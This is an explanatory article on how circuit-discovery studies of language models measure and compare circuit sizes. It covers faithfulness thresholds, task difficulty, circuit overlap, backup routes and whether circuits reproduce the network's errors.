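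CPR and CMD are computed on different circuits. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, explain that the benchmark ranks edges by signed score for CPR and by absolute score for CMD. For IOI in GPT-2, EAP-IG has a CPR of 1.85 and a CMD of 0.03. Both numbers can't come from the same faithfulness curve, because a curve with an average of 1.85 would have a CMD of at least 0.85.

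Ranking edges by absolute score can also make CMD penalize a method for finding edges that matter. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) argues that a method that correctly identifies strong opposing edges will include them in its circuits, which lowers faithfulness and raises CMD. Nikankin and colleagues address this by reserving a share of each circuit for edges with positive scores. For IOI in GPT-2, this cut CMD from 0.041 to 0.022 on their validation prompts without changing the edge scores.

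The signs of edge scores aren't always reliable, though. When Nikankin and colleagues recalculated the scores on ten random resamples of the IOI prompts, 9.1% of the edges in GPT-2 had positive scores in some samples and negative scores in others. Leaving out edges with uncertain signs raised CPR from 2.93 to 3.19 but worsened CMD from 0.041 to 0.097. A researcher who wants the best-performing circuit would therefore choose different edges from one who wants the closest match to the network.

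### Fixing the size

Researchers can also choose a size in advance and report its faithfulness. This works well on the plateau, where a size based on a threshold is least reliable, because faithfulness there depends little on the size chosen. In Elimadi's ordinary model, going from 1,000 to 8,000 edges changes the score by only 0.04.

When circuits are compared at a fixed size, the size chosen can still determine which model looks better. Elimadi's ordinary model has the more faithful IOI circuit at 512 edges, but at 2,000 edges the adversarially trained model's circuit is more faithful, at 0.97 versus 0.89.

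A fixed size may also be much larger than the task requires. The 5% circuits in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* have about 80,000 edges each in Llama-3.1 8B. At that size, a circuit for addition had a faithfulness of 0.92. A circuit found from a mixture of addition prompts and prompts about which object is in which box had the same faithfulness, although only 43% of its edges were also in the addition circuit.

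Most of the other edges came from the circuit for the box task, which scored only 0.12 on addition when tested alone, so addition can probably reach 0.92 with far fewer than 5% of the edges. The score at 5% doesn't show this, but a search for the smallest circuit with faithfulness above 85% might.

On the other hand, reporting faithfulness at a fixed size can give useful information about circuits that a threshold would reject. *Query Circuits* (2025) looks for the edges behind a model's answers to individual prompts. On multiple-choice exam questions, one of its methods reached a faithfulness of about 0.6 with 5,000 of the 386,713 edges in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, or 1.3%. An 85% threshold would reject all of these circuits, even though they recover more than half of the behavior with so few edges.

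### Weighting every edge

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, avoids deciding which edges are in the circuit at all. Sun's reason is that the usual kind of circuit can be highly sensitive to the metric and the threshold. A "soft circuit" instead gives every edge $e$ a weight:

$$c(e) = \mathbb{E}\big[L(M_{\{e\}}(x), y) - L(M(x), y)\big]$$

where $M$ is the network, $M_{\{e\}}$ is the network with only edge $e$ ablated, $L$ is the performance metric, and the average is over prompts $x$ with right answers $y$. To compare two tasks, Sun ranks all the edges by weight for each task and calculates the correlation between the rankings.

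Sun applied this to 64 types of addition problem in Gemma-2 2B, with one to eight digits in each of the two numbers. Grouping types whose rankings had a correlation of at least 0.6 gave roughly five families. One contained problems with a longer first number, and another those with a longer second number. Moving the longer number from one position to the other also changed the model's accuracy, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points. Sun couldn't have found these families from circuit sizes alone, because two circuits can have the same number of edges without sharing any.

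But the number of families also depends on a threshold. With a correlation threshold of 0.4, all 64 types belong to one family, and as the threshold approaches 1, each type becomes its own family. Sun found that 80% of the families appear at thresholds between 0.58 and 0.79. Soft circuits remove the cut-off for including an edge, but researchers still need one to decide whether two tasks use the same circuit.

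Soft circuits have other drawbacks. Ablating one edge at a time can miss backup parts. The rank correlation also counts the order of tens of thousands of weak edges as much as the order of the strongest ones, though the order of weak edges may be mostly noise. Because every edge has a weight, a soft circuit has no size. When Sun needed ordinary circuits to compare, Sun kept the 200 components with the highest weights.

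## Does a larger circuit mean a harder task?

A larger circuit does not necessarily mean a harder task. In Hanna and colleagues' ten-task comparison, the circuit for naming the category something belongs to ("Roses are a type of" calls for "flower") is large, even though the models almost never get that task wrong. Another result does appear to fit the idea that a network uses more of its parts for harder tasks, since the circuit for naming an object's color has more than four times as many edges as the circuit for subject-verb agreement.

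### Ten tasks in five models

Hanna and colleagues were studying whether language models separate formal from functional competence, as the human brain may do, rather than how hard tasks are. Formal competence means getting the form of language right, including grammar and word meaning, while functional competence means using language to reason, recall facts or follow a situation. Kyle Mahowald and colleagues drew this distinction in 2024 and argued that language models are much better at the formal side. If circuit size tracked difficulty, we would expect functional tasks to have larger circuits.

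The five formal tasks are:

- subject-verb agreement
- gendered pronouns ("The heroine went home because" calls for "she")
- negative polarity ("The customer that the managers liked has" can continue with "never" but not "ever")
- hypernymy, the category task with the roses
- the wug test, which asks for the plural or singular of a made-up word such as "trult"

The five functional tasks are IOI, Greater-Than, entity tracking (identifying the object in a given box), colored objects, and recalling a country's capital. Hanna and colleagues used 500 prompts per task in Llama-3 8B, Gemma-2 2B, and 7B versions of Qwen, Mistral and OLMo.

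The functional circuits weren't consistently larger. The table lists the tasks whose circuits the study describes as small or large, with accuracies averaged over the five models.

| Task | Type | Circuit size | Mean accuracy | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | Formal | 0.71% of edges | 0.95 | 0.92, 0.98 |
| Gendered pronouns | Formal | Small | 0.99 | 0.98, 1.00 |
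| Country's capital | Functional | Small | 0.95 | 0.93, 0.97 |
| Hypernymy | Formal | Large | 0.98 | 0.97, 0.99 |
| IOI | Functional | Large | 0.68 | 0.55, 0.79 |
| Entity tracking | Functional | Large | 0.78 | 0.42, 0.99 |
| Colored objects | Functional | 3.00% of edges | 0.87 | 0.55, 1.00 |

Three of the four large circuits belong to the tasks with the lowest accuracy in the table, so circuit size and error rate may be somewhat related. But hypernymy has a large circuit and an accuracy of 0.98, while recalling capitals has a small circuit and a slightly lower accuracy. IOI has the lowest accuracy, yet its circuit is smaller than the one for colored objects.

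Comparing individual models would be more useful than comparing averages. Qwen names the right color on every prompt, and OLMo does so on only 55% of them. If models that make more errors had larger circuits, OLMo's circuit for this task should be much larger than Qwen's. We can't check this because Hanna and colleagues report only the average size over the five models.

### Three meanings of "hard"

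A task can be hard because the model often fails at it, because it takes many steps, or because people find it difficult, and these don't always go together. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* varies the number of boxes in an entity-tracking task. Going from two boxes to five gives the model more to keep track of, and GPT-2 small's accuracy falls from 50% to 23%. But Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rises from 68% to 98%, and Llama-3.1 8B's stays at about 95%.

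There is no direct reason for a circuit's size to follow the model's error rate, because faithfulness is measured relative to the model's own performance. A model might do a task poorly because only one weak attention head contributes to it, in which case the circuit would be tiny.

The number of steps is more closely related to size, because each step needs some component to carry it out. But circuits also grow when many components do the same step. Suppose a network solves one task with a chain of three heads, each reading the previous one's output. This circuit has four edges, including those from the input and to the output. The network solves another task in a single step, using 50 heads that share the work and each read the input and write to the output. That circuit has 100 edges.

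Something like this could explain the large hypernymy circuit, since a model may store what it knows about roses and diamonds in different places. But recalling capitals also draws on many separate facts, and its circuit is small. Without tracing the edges, we can't tell whether the hypernymy circuit has more steps, more parallel parts, or more edges for some other reason.

How hard people find a task is an even worse guide to the size of its circuit. Hanna and colleagues didn't test people on their prompts, but most people would find it easier to read an object's color off a list than to recall the capital of an unfamiliar country. The color task nevertheless has the larger circuit.

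### What else makes circuits differ in size?

The accuracies in the table aren't all measured the same way. For agreement and gendered pronouns, Hanna and colleagues count a prompt as correct if the model gives the right words more probability than the wrong ones. For the other tasks in the table, the right word has to be the model's top prediction out of its whole vocabulary. After "Alice gave a bottle of water to", a model might reasonably predict "the" or "her", which would count as an error.

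Llama-3 8B scores only 0.55 on IOI under this rule. The original GPT-2 small has less than a fiftieth as many parameters but scores 99.7% in Elimadi's test, which only requires the right name to have a higher logit than the wrong one. The prompts differ, but most of the gap probably comes from the scoring. Under the more lenient rule, IOI might look like one of the easiest tasks in the table.

The task metrics differ too. Hanna and colleagues use a difference in probability for agreement, hypernymy, the wug test and Greater-Than, and a difference in logits for the rest. Tigges and colleagues generally prefer logit differences, which may better reveal parts of the model that work against the right answer. They explain that studies also use probability because tasks such as agreement and Greater-Than have many right and wrong answers, and a logit difference compares only one of each.

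The choice matters because probabilities level off near 0 and 1. If only two continuations are plausible, a logit difference of $d$ corresponds to a probability difference of $\tanh(d/2)$. Suppose the intact network has a logit difference of 6, the corrupted network has no preference, and the circuit has a logit difference of 3. Then

$$F_{\text{logit}} = \frac{3}{6} = 0.50, \qquad F_{\text{prob}} = \frac{\tanh(1.5)}{\tanh(3)} = \frac{0.905}{0.995} = 0.91.$$

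The same circuit fails an 85% threshold on logits and passes it on probabilities. A probability metric can therefore make the circuit smaller when a model is very confident. This could partly explain why the agreement circuit is small. It can't explain the size of the hypernymy circuit, which is large despite the probability metric.

The corrupted prompts also change different amounts of information. For agreement, the corrupted prompt changes only the number of the subject, from "keys" to "key". For colored objects, it changes both the colors in the list and the object in the question, so the circuit has to include edges that carry information from each. If the corrupted prompt kept the list and asked about a different object in it, edges that carry only information from the list would have the same values in both runs. Many of them could then drop out of the circuit, even though naming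 the color would be just as hard.

Longer prompts may have a similar effect. The graph has one set of edges for the whole prompt, and an edge can be included in the circuit if it matters at any token position. The agreement prompt "The keys on the cabinet" has five words, while Hanna and colleagues' example for colored objects has 20. Hypernymy is again the exception, because its prompt, "Roses are a type of", also has only five words.

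#### Noise from a small gap

Faithfulness divides by $m - m_0$, the gap between the intact and corrupted networks' scores. An error of $e$ in the circuit's score $m_C$ therefore changes faithfulness by

$$\Delta F = \frac{e}{m - m_0}.$$

An error of 0.1 changes faithfulness by 0.02 if the gap is 5 and by 0.2 if the gap is 0.5. The gap's size matters relative to the noise, so a gap of 0.5 isn't necessarily a problem for a probability metric, where typical errors are also smaller. A small gap is a problem when a model scores the right answer only slightly above the wrong one and the difference varies a lot from prompt to prompt.

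By Elimadi's IOI scores for GPT-2 small with ordinary extra training, the 85% circuit has 1,000 edges. An error that raised or lowered every score except the full graph's by 0.02 would keep the reported size between 1,000 and 2,000 edges. If the error raised the scores by 0.2, a circuit of 512 edges would pass, and if it lowered them by 0.2, the only tested circuit to pass would be the full graph of 32,491 edges.

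Random errors also tend to make circuits look too small when researchers stop at the first size that passes, because each size that should fail has a chance of passing by luck. Tasks that a model does weakly are more likely to have small gaps, so noise could produce a relationship between difficulty and circuit size that is unrelated to how the model does the task.

#### 85% of a weak performance

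Even without noise, circuits at the same threshold may perform at very different levels. On Greater-Than, Elimadi's ordinary model scores 0.671 and the adversarially trained model scores 0.442. If the corrupted score is about zero for both, an 85% circuit has to score 0.57 in the ordinary model but only 0.38 in the adversarially trained one. A small circuit in the adversarially trained model might mean that the model does the task efficiently, or that there is less performance to recover.

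For this reason, Elimadi doesn't use Greater-Than to compare the two models' circuit sizes. The same problem is harder to fix when comparing circuit sizes between tasks. We can train two models to the same accuracy on one task, but there is no obvious way to decide when a model is as good at picking a name as it is at picking a year.

### Greater-Than and IOI at four thresholds

With Elimadi's scores, we can compare two tasks in one model using the same ranking method and circuit sizes. The table gives the first tested size that reaches each threshold in the ordinary model. Each size is known only to within one step, so the last column gives the range of possible ratios.

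| Threshold | Greater-Than | IOI | Ratio | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 128 edges | 512 edges | 4 | 2 to 8 |
| 85% | 128 | 1,000 | 8 | 4 to 16 |
| 90% | 256 | 4,000 | 16 | 8 to 31 |
| 95% | 8,000 | 16,000 | 2 | 1 to 4 |

With a 90% threshold, the IOI circuit is about 16 times as large as the Greater-Than circuit, but with a 95% threshold it is only twice as large. The rise in this ratio from 4 to 16 might come from the spacing of the tested circuit sizes, because the ranges of possible ratios overlap. The spacing can't explain the fall from 16 to 2 unless a smaller circuit between two tested sizes would also have passed the threshold.

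The two curves have different shapes. The Greater-Than circuit scores 0.88 with only 128 edges, then gains little until it has thousands more. The IOI circuit needs more edges to become useful, and it has a long plateau just below 95%. Comparing the circuits at 85% therefore mostly shows how many edges each task needs before its circuit starts to work well, while comparing them at 95% mostly shows how many weak edges it takes to recover the last few percentage points.

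The order of circuit sizes at 85% faithfulness fits the circuits that researchers traced by hand, where the IOI circuit has more steps than the Greater-Than one. But Elimadi scores Greater-Than with a difference in probability and IOI with a difference in logits, which we would expect to favor Greater-Than. The experiment can't separate the effect of the extra steps from the effect of the metric.

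In the adversarially trained model, Greater-Than also has the smaller circuit at 70%, 85% and 90%. At 95%, the circuits for both tasks first pass at 2,000 edges. Both failed at 1,000, so the smallest passing circuit for either task could be almost twice as large as the other's.

### Can we trust the order but not the ratio?

Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026) take a middle position in *ApproxBrain*, arguing that when two tasks differ in difficulty, the order of their circuit sizes is meaningful but the magnitudes aren't comparable. The GPT-2 results seem at first to support this view. The ratio in the ordinary model varies from 2 to 16, but the Greater-Than circuit is smaller at all four thresholds.

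Their own evidence comes from simulations of a fruit fly's nervous system, based on a map of its neurons and connections. They look for the fewest neurons that can still produce a behavior when the rest are silent. One model simulates walking with 4,604 neurons. The rhythm task requires the active motor neurons to have a high enough average score for rhythmic activity. The breadth task requires enough motor neurons to be individually rhythmic, in practice about one neuron.

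Every circuit has to include the stimulated neuron and all 144 motor neurons. The search kept 155 neurons for the rhythm task and 149 for the breadth task, so the rhythm circuit is only 4% larger in total. If we count only the neurons beyond the required 145, the rhythm circuit has 10 and the breadth circuit has 4, so it is 2.5 times as large. The size of the difference therefore depends on whether we count the required neurons. The MLP edges that all tasks share create the same ambiguity in language models.

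Another result in the study undermines this order, although Mahdavi and colleagues note that a weaker version of their search also produced it. They tested a 148-neuron circuit for the rhythm task, which other researchers had already published, on 32 new random settings of the simulation. Its rhythm score fell by an average of 0.017, well within the 0.05 they allowed when they compared the tasks. The smallest known circuit for the rhythm task therefore has 148 neurons, one fewer than the smallest they found for the breadth task, which reverses the order.

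The breadth task may not need more neurons, because a better search might find a smaller circuit for it too. Each reported size is only an upper limit, so knowing that one task needs at most 155 neurons and another at most 149 doesn't tell us which needs more. To establish the order, we would also need a lower limit for the task with the larger circuit.

Which task has the larger circuit can also depend on the direction of the search. With a 90% threshold, scanning Elimadi's circuits from largest to smallest gives 8,000 edges for Greater-Than and 4,000 for IOI in the ordinary model, and 2,000 and 1,000 in the adversarially trained one. Greater-Than now has the larger circuit in both models, because its score reaches 0.90 and then drops below it again as edges are added.

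Changing the threshold can also change which circuit is larger. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) ranked models with different training histories by circuit size, using a maximum prediction error for the circuit instead of a minimum faithfulness. The ranking changed when they raised this maximum from 0.04 to 0.08.

Some orderings of tasks by circuit size are still well supported. At 85% faithfulness, the IOI circuit is at least four times as large as the Greater-Than circuit in both of Elimadi's models, whichever way we scan the tested sizes. This ordering is more convincing than one based on a 4% difference, though it still applies only to these prompts, metrics and edge rankings.

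### Unequal sizes distort overlap

The edges that circuits share are weak evidence of how hard a task is. If a hard task builds on an easier one, its circuit should contain much of the easier task's circuit. But a larger circuit will usually contain more of any other circuit, even when the two tasks are unrelated.

Hanna and colleagues measure the overlap between circuits with both intersection over union (IoU) and recall. IoU can't exceed the smaller circuit's size divided by the larger's. Recall is the share of one circuit's edges that are also in another, so a large circuit's recall of a small one can be as high as 1.

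The overlap implied by the median IoU of 0.11 also depends on the circuits' sizes. If two circuits are equally large, each shares about 20% of its edges with the other. If one contains 0.71% of the graph and the other 3.00%, the shared edges make up 52% of the smaller circuit but only 12% of the larger.

An IoU of 0.11 is small, but two random circuits with 0.71% and 3.00% of the edges would have an IoU of only about 0.006. Hanna and colleagues found that nearly all the overlaps they measured were significantly higher than those between random circuits. However, this comparison treats every edge as equally likely to be in a circuit, while edges between MLP blocks appear in circuits for almost every task.

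The circuits for some pairs of tasks overlapped more. Those for recalling a country's capital and recalling which country a capital belongs to had an IoU of 0.43. Those for IOI, entity tracking and colored objects averaged 0.27 with one another, perhaps because all three tasks require the model to keep track of who or what is in a situation. But the median was only 0.15 for pairs of formal tasks, compared with 0.11 for both functional and mixed pairs.

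Recall, the share of one circuit's edges that another contains, mostly followed circuit size. The large circuits for hypernymy, IOI, entity tracking and colored objects contained much of the smaller circuits, while the smaller circuits contained little of them. For example, most of the other circuits contained much of the agreement circuit. If two tasks share some generally useful edges, a circuit that includes more of its ranked edges will include more of the shared ones. The overlap therefore doesn't necessarily show that models use grammar as a building block for harder tasks.

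#### Running one task's circuit on another task

Hanna and colleagues also measured cross-task faithfulness, which doesn't require counting edges. The median was 0.11 between different formal tasks and 0.14 between different functional tasks. For pairs with one task of each type, the medians were 0.01 and 0.05, depending on which type the circuit came from.

These scores are low, but they show a pattern that overlap doesn't. When Hanna and colleagues grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them, all five formal tasks formed one cluster. Greater-Than, IOI, entity tracking and colored objects formed another, and the two capital tasks formed a third. Grouping by overlap instead put hypernymy with the IOI group and Greater-Than with agreement. The separation in cross-task faithfulness was clearer when they repeated the analysis with circuits made of nodes or neurons.

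The two measures can disagree because overlap counts every edge equally. Two circuits with 100 edges each that share 99 of them have an IoU of 0.98. But if the edge missing from one circuit is the only route by which the subject's number reaches the output, that circuit might score zero on subject-verb agreement. Conversely, two circuits could share only a few edges, but those edges could account for most of the performance on both tasks.

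Size still has some influence on how well a circuit does on other tasks. The best performers were the circuits for hypernymy and colored objects, both large. The entity-tracking circuit is also large but did poorly, so extra edges help only if they are the right ones. A high cross-task score can also come from leaving out edges that work against the right answer. Hanna and colleagues note that ranking edges by absolute score guards against this less well on other tasks than on the circuit's own task.

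### Which comparisons are most informative?

Circuit sizes are easiest to compare when the task stays the same and the models do it equally well. The prompts, metric and corrupted inputs can then be identical, as in Elimadi's comparison of IOI circuits after ordinary and adversarial training. If one circuit is consistently larger, the difference comes from how the networks do the task or how well the search works on them, not from the task itself.

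Tigges and colleagues found that larger models had circuits with more nodes, even though all but the smallest models tended to reach about the same performance on each task by the end of training. The correlation between model size and circuit size was 0.6 for gendered pronouns, 0.72 for IOI and agreement, and 0.9 for Greater-Than. Larger models have more nodes that a circuit could include, and the averages include early stages of training when the models couldn't yet do the tasks. Still, a task doesn't become harder because a larger model is doing it, so a larger circuit doesn't necessarily mean a harder task.

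Circuit size also fluctuated during training, sometimes considerably. Tigges and colleagues found that the models kept using the same main steps for IOI even as individual heads gained and lost their roles. The number of nodes in a circuit can therefore change a lot while the task and the basic method stay the same.

When models differ in performance, the worse ones can have larger circuits. Sheng and Fu trained small transformers to choose the next step of a proof in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. In their most compact type of circuit, the models with the highest accuracy on proofs that combine several rules used the smallest share of nodes. This fits the idea that a model needs more parts for a task that is hard for it, but the models were also trained differently, which could have affected both accuracy and circuit size.

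#### Making one task harder

The next best option is to use graded versions of one task, where researchers add another name, box or number but keep the metric and the type of corrupted prompt the same. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* did this for IOI with two or three people, entity tracking with two to eight boxes, sums of two or three numbers, and repeated sequences that require the model to match a longer pattern.

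Every circuit in the study had 5% of the model's edges, so the results don't show whether harder versions of a task need larger circuits. The study did test whether a circuit for one version works on another. In one experiment with Llama-3.1 8B, a circuit for sums of three numbers also worked for sums of two, but the circuit for two numbers didn't work for three. We would expect this if the longer sum uses the mechanism for the shorter one plus something extra. The study notes that different mechanisms that partly overlap could also produce such one-way results.

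One-way results are common even when difficulty hardly changes. The study also varied the wording and the position of the answer, and across all variations, 86 of 136 pairs of circuits worked in only one direction. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for prompts about the first of eight boxes had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those prompts but only 0.27 on prompts about the last. Both sets of prompts had the same number of boxes, and the model's accuracy was at least 96% at every position the study reports.

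A task can also get harder with no sign that the model needs different edges. GPT-2 small's accuracy on repeated sequences fell from 100% to 65% as the patterns got longer, but each version's circuit worked on all the other versions. This doesn't prove that the smallest circuits are the same, because a circuit with 5% of the edges might be large enough to hide a difference.

Sheng and Fu's proof tasks give the clearest evidence that extra steps in a task can require extra parts in the circuit. An easy task might be to prove "$p$ and $q$" from separate proofs of $p$ and $q$. A harder one is to prove "($p$ and $q$) or $r$" without a proof of $r$, which requires the rule for "and" as well as the rule for "or". Sheng and Fu wrote the tasks, so they know which rules each proof combines. They measured how much of the circuit for a task that combines rules lay outside the circuits for the single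 rules.

The share was 34% in one group of models and 16% in a second group that had seen more varied prompts. Both groups first trained on a mix of single-rule and combined tasks, then improved on the combined tasks by 25 and 31 percentage points during reinforcement learning. The share was at most 5.4% in the other groups, which did much worse. Sheng and Fu treat the link between the extra nodes and the improvement as only a directional pattern, because just two groups had both.

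They also removed the extra nodes from one of the better models. Its accuracy on the five combined tasks fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, while its accuracy on the matching single-rule tasks stayed at 99.5% or higher. The model therefore relies on these nodes to combine rules, though much more for some proofs than for others.

Even here, the extra step doesn't necessarily make the circuit much larger. If 34% of a circuit lies outside the single-rule circuits, the other 66% lies inside them, so the whole circuit can be at most about 1.5 times their joint size. It could be smaller than their joint size, since it doesn't have to include all of their nodes.

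#### Comparing different tasks

Comparing circuit sizes across different tasks supports the weakest conclusions, because the metric, corrupted prompt, prompt length and the model's competence can all change at once. Hanna and colleagues' search needed an average of 3.00% of edges to recover 85% of the models' performance at naming colors, about four times the 0.71% it needed for agreement. To claim that naming colors is harder, we would need evidence that the difference remains at more than one threshold when both tasks use the same metric and comparable corrupted prompts.

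## Can a circuit pass the threshold and still misdescribe the network?

A circuit can pass an 85% threshold even if it leaves out parts the intact network relies on, or reaches the answer in a way the intact network never does.

### Backup routes and opposing parts

Suppose two attention heads each send an MLP block a signal of 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The block outputs 1 if it receives at least one signal, and its output is the task metric. A circuit with only the first head has a faithfulness of 1 because one signal is enough, but it leaves out the network's second route to the answer.

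*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways that two signals can combine. In an OR gate either signal is enough, in an AND gate both are needed, and in an ADDER gate their contributions add up. The smallest fully faithful circuit needs every edge of the AND and ADDER gates, but only one edge of each OR gate. The inverse test looks for the smallest circuit that does the most damage when removed, which needs every edge of the OR and ADDER gates, but only one edge of each AND gate. Searching for the smallest circuit above a faithfulness threshold therefore tends to leave out the backups in OR gates.

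The search determines which of the two heads survives. Corrupting one head's edge while keeping the other clean doesn't change the output, so a ranking based on such effects puts both edges at the bottom. ACDC, Conmy and colleagues' search method, goes through the edges in order and permanently removes each one that hardly affects the output. It removes the first head's edge, which makes the second essential. In the opposite order, it would keep the first head.

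EAP-IG can sometimes find both edges. Suppose the block outputs the sum of the two signals, capped at 1. At the five steps between the corrupted and clean prompts, the sum is 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0, so the slope is 1 at the first two steps and 0 at the other three. Each edge scores −0.4, even though corrupting either one alone has no effect.

Chen and colleagues solve this by running the search in both directions. Starting from a corrupted run and restoring one clean value at a time reveals both edges of an OR gate, because either signal alone restores the output. This reverse test misses AND gates, where restoring one signal does nothing, so they combine it with the usual test.

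Chen and colleagues compared combined and standard circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges in GPT-2 small, using IOI, Greater-Than and a task about choosing between words like "themselves" and "herself". Removing a combined circuit did noticeably more damage than removing a standard one of the same size, and the combined circuits varied less across 30 random seeds. But the two kinds were about equally faithful, so a faithfulness threshold can't be used to distinguish them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this similarity makes it hard to show that the combined circuits are better.

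A search can also leave out parts that work against the right answer when their effects cancel those of helpful parts. If one head adds 0.3 to faithfulness and another subtracts 0.3, leaving out both keeps the score the same and makes the circuit smaller. Ranking edges by absolute effect helps prevent this, but a search that directly rewards small and faithful circuits favors dropping both heads.

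To find out whether two parts back each other up, we have to replace both at once. Let $Y_{00}$ be the metric when neither part is replaced, $Y_{10}$ and $Y_{01}$ the metric when only one is, and $Y_{11}$ the metric when both are. Then

$$T = Y_{11} - Y_{10} - Y_{01} + Y_{00}$$

is zero if the two effects simply add up. For the OR gate, it is $0 - 1 - 1 + 1 = -1$.

Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, applied this test to the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. They paired the heads that steer attention away from "John" with the name movers, which copy "Mary" to the output. In a typical run, $T$ was 2.6% of the name mover's usual effect, though the largest single value was 17%. The two effects are therefore nearly additive, and the departures from additivity were also small on 24 new prompts.

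This is reassuring about that pair, but it provides little evidence about backup heads. Kadu and colleagues fixed the name mover's output in each run, so the test couldn't show whether the earlier head changes what the name mover copies. They also didn't pair the name movers with their backup heads, where we would expect a larger interaction.

### The network's mistakes

Opposing parts of the network may cancel out on average but not on every prompt. When the parts pushing against the right answer are unusually strong, the network may answer wrongly while a circuit without the opposing parts answers correctly. Such prompts hardly affect an average over all prompts if the network rarely makes mistakes.

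*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 IOI prompts. A circuit that always chose the right name would therefore agree with the network on 99.1% of prompts without reproducing any of its errors.

The study tested the original IOI circuit and circuits from three automated methods. For two of these methods, EAP-IG and Edge Pruning, it used the smallest tested circuit with at least 85% normalized faithfulness. Edge Pruning uses gradient descent to learn which edges to keep. With average activations as replacement values, the four circuits matched the network on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts it got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong. The original circuit had a faithfulness of 0.96 but reproduced only 15% of the network's errors. EAP-IG did best, but its circuit contained 6,498 edges,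 a fifth of those in the graph.

One objection is that networks tend to make mistakes when two answers are nearly tied, so any small disturbance could change the choice. Zhang and colleagues checked this by comparing errors with correct answers that the network had chosen by similar margins. For a Llama model on difficult science questions, the circuit was no longer worse at reproducing errors than correct answers. With 2% of the edges, it reproduced 55% of the errors and 47% of the equally close correct answers. On IOI, however, the circuits were still worse at reproducing errors after this adjustment.

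Adding parts to the IOI circuit gives better evidence that it leaves something out. Zhang and colleagues searched for attention heads, each at a particular token position, that would help the circuit reproduce the network's errors. On 26,000 new prompts, adding 63 of these head-position pairs raised the share of errors reproduced from 14% to 75%, while agreement on correct answers fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. With random pairs added instead, the circuit reproduced 17% to 41% of the errors, and simply biasing it toward the repeated name reproduced 20%.

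Some of the added heads carry information about the object in the sentence. In prompts with phrases like "gave a bone to", Zhang and colleagues replaced only the information these heads read from "bone" with the corresponding information for "snack". This restored the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts where the larger circuit had reproduced an error that the original circuit had not. The object is irrelevant to who receives it, but it affects how strongly the network steers attention away from the repeated name. The original circuit omits this influence, so it can't explain those mistakes.

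The original circuit may still be a good explanation if researchers only want to know how the network gets IOI right. They would need a different circuit to explain how the network chooses a name in general. A circuit that reproduces the network's errors isn't necessarily a good explanation either, since a crude bias toward wrong answers can reproduce some of them. Zhang and colleagues treat reproducing errors as a necessary but not sufficient test.

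### Different circuits for the same task

If a network has several routes to an answer, different circuits can all perform well. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* reports two IOI circuits in GPT-2 small, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that both chose the right name on every prompt. They share 96 edges, or 4.1% of the distinct edges in the two circuits. Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46.

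The researchers searched for one circuit, then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing its edges. They measured each circuit's accuracy after setting every edge outside it to zero, so the perfect scores don't show how much of the network's logit difference each circuit preserves.

Each circuit also passes a removal test. When the researchers removed either one, the rest of the network chose the right name only about 46% of the time. This is surprising, because removing the first circuit leaves 93% of the second in place, and the complete second circuit works perfectly when everything else is switched off. Either the 96 shared edges are crucial to both circuits, or the remaining edges interfere with the second circuit. In both cases, the second circuit doesn't fully take over when the first is removed.

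The researchers then ran the penalized search 20 times. The circuits averaged 929 edges and 99.6% accuracy, but only 11 edges appeared in all of them. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* concludes that a task has many valid circuits and no single privileged one. But the 11 shared edges alone were more than 90% accurate.

How much circuits differ also depends on the method. The researchers ran ACDC with different orders for visiting attention heads. About half of an average circuit's edges appeared in every run when the replacement values came from other prompts, but only 14% did when the replacement values were zeros. Edge Pruning's circuits varied much less when they had to match all of the network's predictions instead of only choosing the right name. Most threshold studies use values from corrupted prompts, so their circuits may vary less than the two with 4.1% overlap.

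Makou and colleagues argue that circuits with different edges can still express the same mechanism. In their task, a model sees a sequence of unrelated words, then the start of the same sequence again, and has to continue it. They used ACDC to find 75 circuits across five Pythia models, with three samples of prompts for each of five conditions: four bands of word frequency, from common to rarer words, and a mixed control.

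In the largest model, circuits from different frequency bands had an average intersection over union of 0.37, but two circuits from the same band were almost as different, at 0.39. In all but the smallest model, edges found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the edges common to all five and the full circuits. Makou and colleagues also added edges found in only one condition to the edges common to all five. The accuracy gain on the other conditions was 81% to 97% of the gain on the condition the added edges came from, so these edges helped with copying in general rather than with words of a particular frequency.

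This comparison would mean little if the method couldn't detect two different mechanisms. To check this, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to either copy an answer from the prompt or recall a memorized one, depending on the first token. In six models, separate tests showed that copying and recall depended on different parts of the network. Edges specific to one task's circuit gave no benefit on the other task. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least in a clear case.

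The two studies are more compatible than their titles suggest. Makou and colleagues show, mainly on one simple copying task, that different edges aren't enough evidence for different mechanisms. IOI may involve more variety. When *All Circuits Lead to Rome* banned three of the 11 shared edges, its search couldn't find a circuit with more than 80% accuracy on mixed prompts. It did find accurate circuits for prompts that name "Mary" first and, separately, for those that name "John" first. A circuit for the mixture may combine somewhat different ways of handling the two orders.

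### Circuits that the network may not use

The three banned edges form a circuit that runs from the input to the first MLP block, then to the value input of one attention head, and then to the output. With every other edge set to zero, this circuit chooses the right name 86.7% of the time.

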